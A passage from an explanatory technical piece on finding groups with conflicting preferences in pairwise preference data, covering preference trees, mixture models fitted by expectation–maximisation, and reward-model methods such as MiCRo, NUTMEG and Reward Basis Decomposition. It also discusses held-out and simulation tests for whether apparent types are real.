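The tree therefore found more than differences in how strongly people hold the same preferences. The paper overstates this by calling the older group's preferences completely different from everyone else's, since both that group and the younger women put Barbara first. The older group's dislike of Anni is the clearest reversal, but it rests on 30 people. The tree also split at age 52 because that cutoff made the groups look as different as possible, so new people over 52 would probably differ less from the others.

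Strobl and colleagues suggest that the regular viewers liked Hana for her personality, which they knew from television, rather than for the photographs. If so, the groups were not judging the same material.

A significant split doesn't establish a reversal either. In the paper's second example, 303 business students in Vienna compared six universities for a term abroad. Among those with good French and poor Italian, the tree separated the commerce students from the rest (p = 0.007). Leaving out ties, the model predicts that 56% of the commerce students would choose Paris over London, against 37% of the others. With 60 commerce students, the margin of error on their choices for that pair is about 13 points, so they may not prefer Paris. Another end group, which favoured Barcelona, had only eight members.

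### Unstable trees and trivial splits

More data produce more splits, many of which may not matter. Strobl, Zeileis and colleagues show this in *Detecting parameter heterogeneity in psychometric models by means of model-based recursive partitioning*. They use Rasch trees, which apply the same method to a model of who answers test questions correctly. The tree had two end groups with data from 500 people who took a science quiz, and seven with data from 5,000. The researchers then added a rule based on the size of the difference, measured by an odds ratio that testing organisations use to classify differences as negligible, medium or large. The rule reduced the seven groups to four.

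For preferences, a developer could keep a split only if it reverses the majority preference on at least one pair of options by a margin fixed beforehand. This would also remove splits that reflect only differences in how strongly people prefer the same option.

They also grew trees on 125 resamples of the quiz data to see which splits recurred. The original tree had split twice on whether a person was a student, but the chart of the resampled trees' splits on that characteristic is empty, so apparently none of them used it. Two trees can use different splits and still sort people into the same groups, so it is better to compare the groups than the tree diagrams.

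Trees are least stable when preferences change gradually. In simulations, trees became stable with enough data if the outcome jumped at a threshold, but not if it changed smoothly. If liking for short answers declines steadily with age, a tree will still split people at some age, and a tree fitted to another sample may split them at a different age. The preferences of the youngest and oldest people could still conflict, even though no particular age separates the two groups.

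### Mixture models

When a developer knows only which choices came from the same person, a mixture model can look for types of people. It assumes that each person belongs to one of a fixed number of types, and that each type has its own scores. The usual way to fit it is the expectation–maximisation algorithm:

1. Start with different, perhaps random, scores for each type.
2. For each person, calculate the probability of belonging to each type.
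3. Refit each type's scores to everybody's choices, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that type. Update the sizes of the types as well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The probability in step 2 is

P(type k) = π(k)L(k) / Σ π(j)L(j), summed over all types j,

where π(k) is the proportion of people in type k and L(k) is the probability that a member of type k would have made this person's choices. Different starting scores can lead to different answers, so researchers run the algorithm several times and keep the best fit.

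Suppose that people in the conflict case make several similar choices between short and long answers. Someone who picks the long answer in seven out of ten choices has a 99% probability of belonging to the 30% who prefer long answers. The probability is only 63% for someone who makes a single choice and picks the long answer.

With one choice per person, the algorithm couldn't find these types, because a single type that chooses A 62% of the time fits equally well. Even two choices each aren't enough if all the comparisons are of the same kind. With two types, the three unknowns are the size of the first type and how often each type chooses A. Two choices per person give the proportions of people who chose A never, once or twice. These add up to 100%, so they provide only two equations. Three choices per person provide the third.

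Strobl and colleagues point out that mixture models use characteristics such as age, if at all, only to describe the groups after finding them. They therefore recommend trees when such characteristics are available. But a tree can find only groups that the recorded characteristics define, so it can miss others that a mixture model could find.

### One person with two tastes

One person's preferences can also be a mixture, so two peaks in a learned reward function don't necessarily come from two groups. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated a rater choosing between numbers from −10 to 10. The rater preferred numbers in a narrow range around −2.5 and a broader range around 2.5. A small neural network trained on about 33,000 of the rater's choices learned a single reward function with both peaks.

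Comparisons with something in between would distinguish this rater from two groups with one taste each, as with the very short and very long answers discussed earlier. The rater would almost never choose 0 over −2.5, but people who like only numbers around 2.5 would, because 0 is closer to their favourites. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions about how annotators choose can produce badly adapted language models, and that a population with diverse views might cause this problem.

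If the data lack these in-between comparisons, a model that assigns types to individual choices rather than to people could split one rater into two types. Assigning all of a person's choices to the same type prevents this.

### Types that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train a mixture of reward models without using annotators' identities. A second network reads the prompt and decides how much weight each reward model gets, so the predicted chance of a choice is

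P(A over B) = Σ f(k) σ(s(k, A) − s(k, B)), summed over the reward models k,

where f(k) is the weight of reward model k for that prompt. A penalty keeps one reward model from taking all the weight. Afterwards, a small number of choices that come with information about what the user wants can readjust the weights. The paper reports that the separate reward models capture diverse preferences and that the method improves personalisation.

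These reward models needn't correspond to groups of people. In an earlier example, everybody preferred short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for an explanation. *MiCRo* could give each kind of prompt its own reward model, and the fit might improve even though nobody disagreed.

The training data make this reading more likely. For two of the three datasets, Shen and colleagues started with ratings on separate criteria and turned each criterion into its own set of choices. They then removed the pairs on which all the criteria agreed. On these datasets the method had to separate conflicting criteria, so success doesn't show that it can separate people with conflicting preferences.

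The paper also proves that if the population is a mixture of groups, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no reward function can remove. The lower bound on this error grows with the variance of the groups' scores. Scores also vary between groups that differ only in how strongly they hold the same preferences, so this theorem, like that of Chakraborty and colleagues, can apply even when the groups don't conflict.

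### Why more types fit better

Fit to the training data can't determine the number of types on its own. Adding a type never worsens the best fit, since the new type can have the same scores as an existing one. The usual chi-squared cut-offs don't work either. If there is really only one type, the size and scores of a second are undefined, so the theory behind the cut-offs doesn't apply.

Differences in scale can make a model with two types fit much better than a model with one, even when everyone prefers the same option. Suppose 100 people each make 20 similar choices between A and B, and half of them choose A 90% of the time while the other half choose it 60% of the time. Using two types instead of one would raise twice the log-likelihood by more than 100 on average, although the model would predict A for both types.

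Here is what a second type might look like for different reasons.

| Reason for the second type | Its scores compared with the first type's | New choices by the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Different in no particular pattern | The difference disappears |
| Weaker or less consistent preferences | In the same order but closer together | Both types favour the same options |
| Careless answering | Nearly equal for all options | About half for each option |
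| A misread instruction | Reversed almost everywhere, even for factual errors | Reversed until someone corrects the misunderstanding |
| Conflict | Reversed on some pairs | The types favour opposite options on those pairs |

People's preferences can also vary continuously. If preference for length follows a bell curve centred on zero, a two-type model will divide people into one type that likes long answers and one that dislikes them. Some of these people do want opposite things, but they don't form two distinct groups, and a three-type model might fit even better.

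### Separating careless annotators from a minority

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a model for data that contains both careless answers and disagreement between groups. The model estimates each group's correct label for every item, and how often each annotator ignores their group's label and answers carelessly. It doesn't find the groups itself, so the developer has to supply each annotator's group. The paper suggests that annotator types inferred from behaviour could be used instead, but doesn't test this.

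In a simulation, 150 annotators were split into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%. They labelled 500 items, with five labels per item, and the researchers varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed and the rate of careless answers. Methods that assume one correct label per item became less accurate for the minority as disagreement increased. *NUTMEG* recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method that assumes a single correct label.

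The minority's labels were still harder to recover, partly because about a third of items would have had no minority annotator among their five. In a second simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 30%, but a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15 labels per item.

When disagreement was rare, the model also overestimated how often the groups disagreed. An estimate that two groups disagree on a few per cent of items could therefore be an artefact of the method.

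On real data, Ivey and colleagues defined groups by age, gender, race and education. Classifiers trained on *NUTMEG*'s labels were better at predicting how each group would rate a text's politeness than classifiers trained on the other kinds of labels. For offensiveness there was no significant difference, which Ivey and colleagues take to mean that opinions didn't vary systematically by group. That may be so, but opinions could equally have divided along other lines, for example between people who do and don't mind swearing. *NUTMEG* assumes that careful members of a group always agree, so it would treat someone who consistently dissents from their own group as careless.

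### Testing types on held-out people

A new person's type is unknown, so to test a mixture model on held-out people, the developer uses some of each person's choices to estimate their type and then predicts the rest. In the conflict case, the developer could correctly classify nearly everyone from ten choices each, and accuracy on the remaining choices would be 79%, almost as high as with known groups.

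Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a similar test with individual users instead of types. Their model gives every response the score

s(response) = (shared weights + user's own deviation) · features.

The deviation can be large enough to reverse the shared weights, so the model can represent conflicting preferences. The features come from an existing reward model, which the researchers left unchanged.

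On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons per user, the model correctly predicted 67% of held-out choices, versus 64% for the existing reward model. The gain came from the shared weights, since setting all the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was much the same for users with more than 200 comparisons. For 60 users who were not in the training data, adding a personal deviation learned from 5 to 50 of their choices never beat using the shared weights alone. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than another user's weights did.

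A method's fit to its training data can be very misleading. LoRe, an older method in the same study, builds each user's reward from a few shared reward functions. It correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of held-out ones.

Testing on held-out data does not reveal an artefact that affects the training and test data alike. LoRe's published code formatted the rejected responses differently from the chosen ones, so a model could identify the preferred response from stray brackets and quotation marks. Held-out accuracy was about 98%, but it fell to about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting.

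### Simulated populations

A developer can use simulation to estimate how much a second type would improve the fit by chance alone. The developer fits a one-type model to the real data, uses it to simulate choices by the same people on the same pairs, and measures how much adding a second type improves the fit to the simulated choices. To count as evidence of a second type, the gain on the real data should be larger than nearly all the gains from many such simulations. In a stricter version, the simulated people share one ranking but have different scales. If the real gain is still larger, differences in consistency are an unlikely explanation.

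When a method finds no types, it should be tested on data with differences planted on purpose, to check that it can detect them. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with different tastes, and each user's own weights predicted their choices about 40 points better than another user's weights did. They also used the features of real PRISM responses to simulate two groups of users with opposite preferences about one added characteristic. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can evidently detect strong differences, even with as little data per user as PRISM has.

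This makes widespread, strong conflict in PRISM and Community Alignment less likely but doesn't rule out conflict on particular subjects. The planted groups disagreed about a characteristic that affected every comparison, while a real disagreement about politics would affect only some comparisons. The researchers also planted the difference directly in the features, but the real features came from a pooled reward model, which, as explained earlier, may represent disputed characteristics poorly. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences.

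### Refitting on other people

Types that reflect lasting differences should reappear when the developer fits the model to a different half of the annotators. The numbering of the types is arbitrary, so type 1 in one half may correspond to type 2 in the other. Comparing predictions is safer than comparing weights. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model to two separate halves of 941 users, the shared weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92. Both sets of weights also predicted the choices of one half about equally well.

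Stability isn't enough on its own. Careless annotators will form a type in both halves, and so will people who answer less consistently.

### Checking for reversed rankings

To find out whether two types conflict, the developer has to list the pairs on which they favour opposite options and check those pairs with new choices, not the ones used to sort people into types. Suppose everyone decides ten similar comparisons by tossing a coin, and the developer sorts people by whether they chose A or B more often, leaving out those who split evenly. The type that chose A more often will have chosen it about 66% of the time and the other type about 34%, but both will choose A half the time on the next comparison.

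New choices on the listed pairs also show how far the disagreement extends. A developer would need to handle a type that prefers long answers for explanatory questions but agrees with everyone else about factual ones differently from a type that prefers long answers everywhere. If the opposite majorities persist, the developer can look for a recorded characteristic that predicts a person's type. If there is none, the conflict is just as real, but the developer would need several choices from each new user to identify their type.
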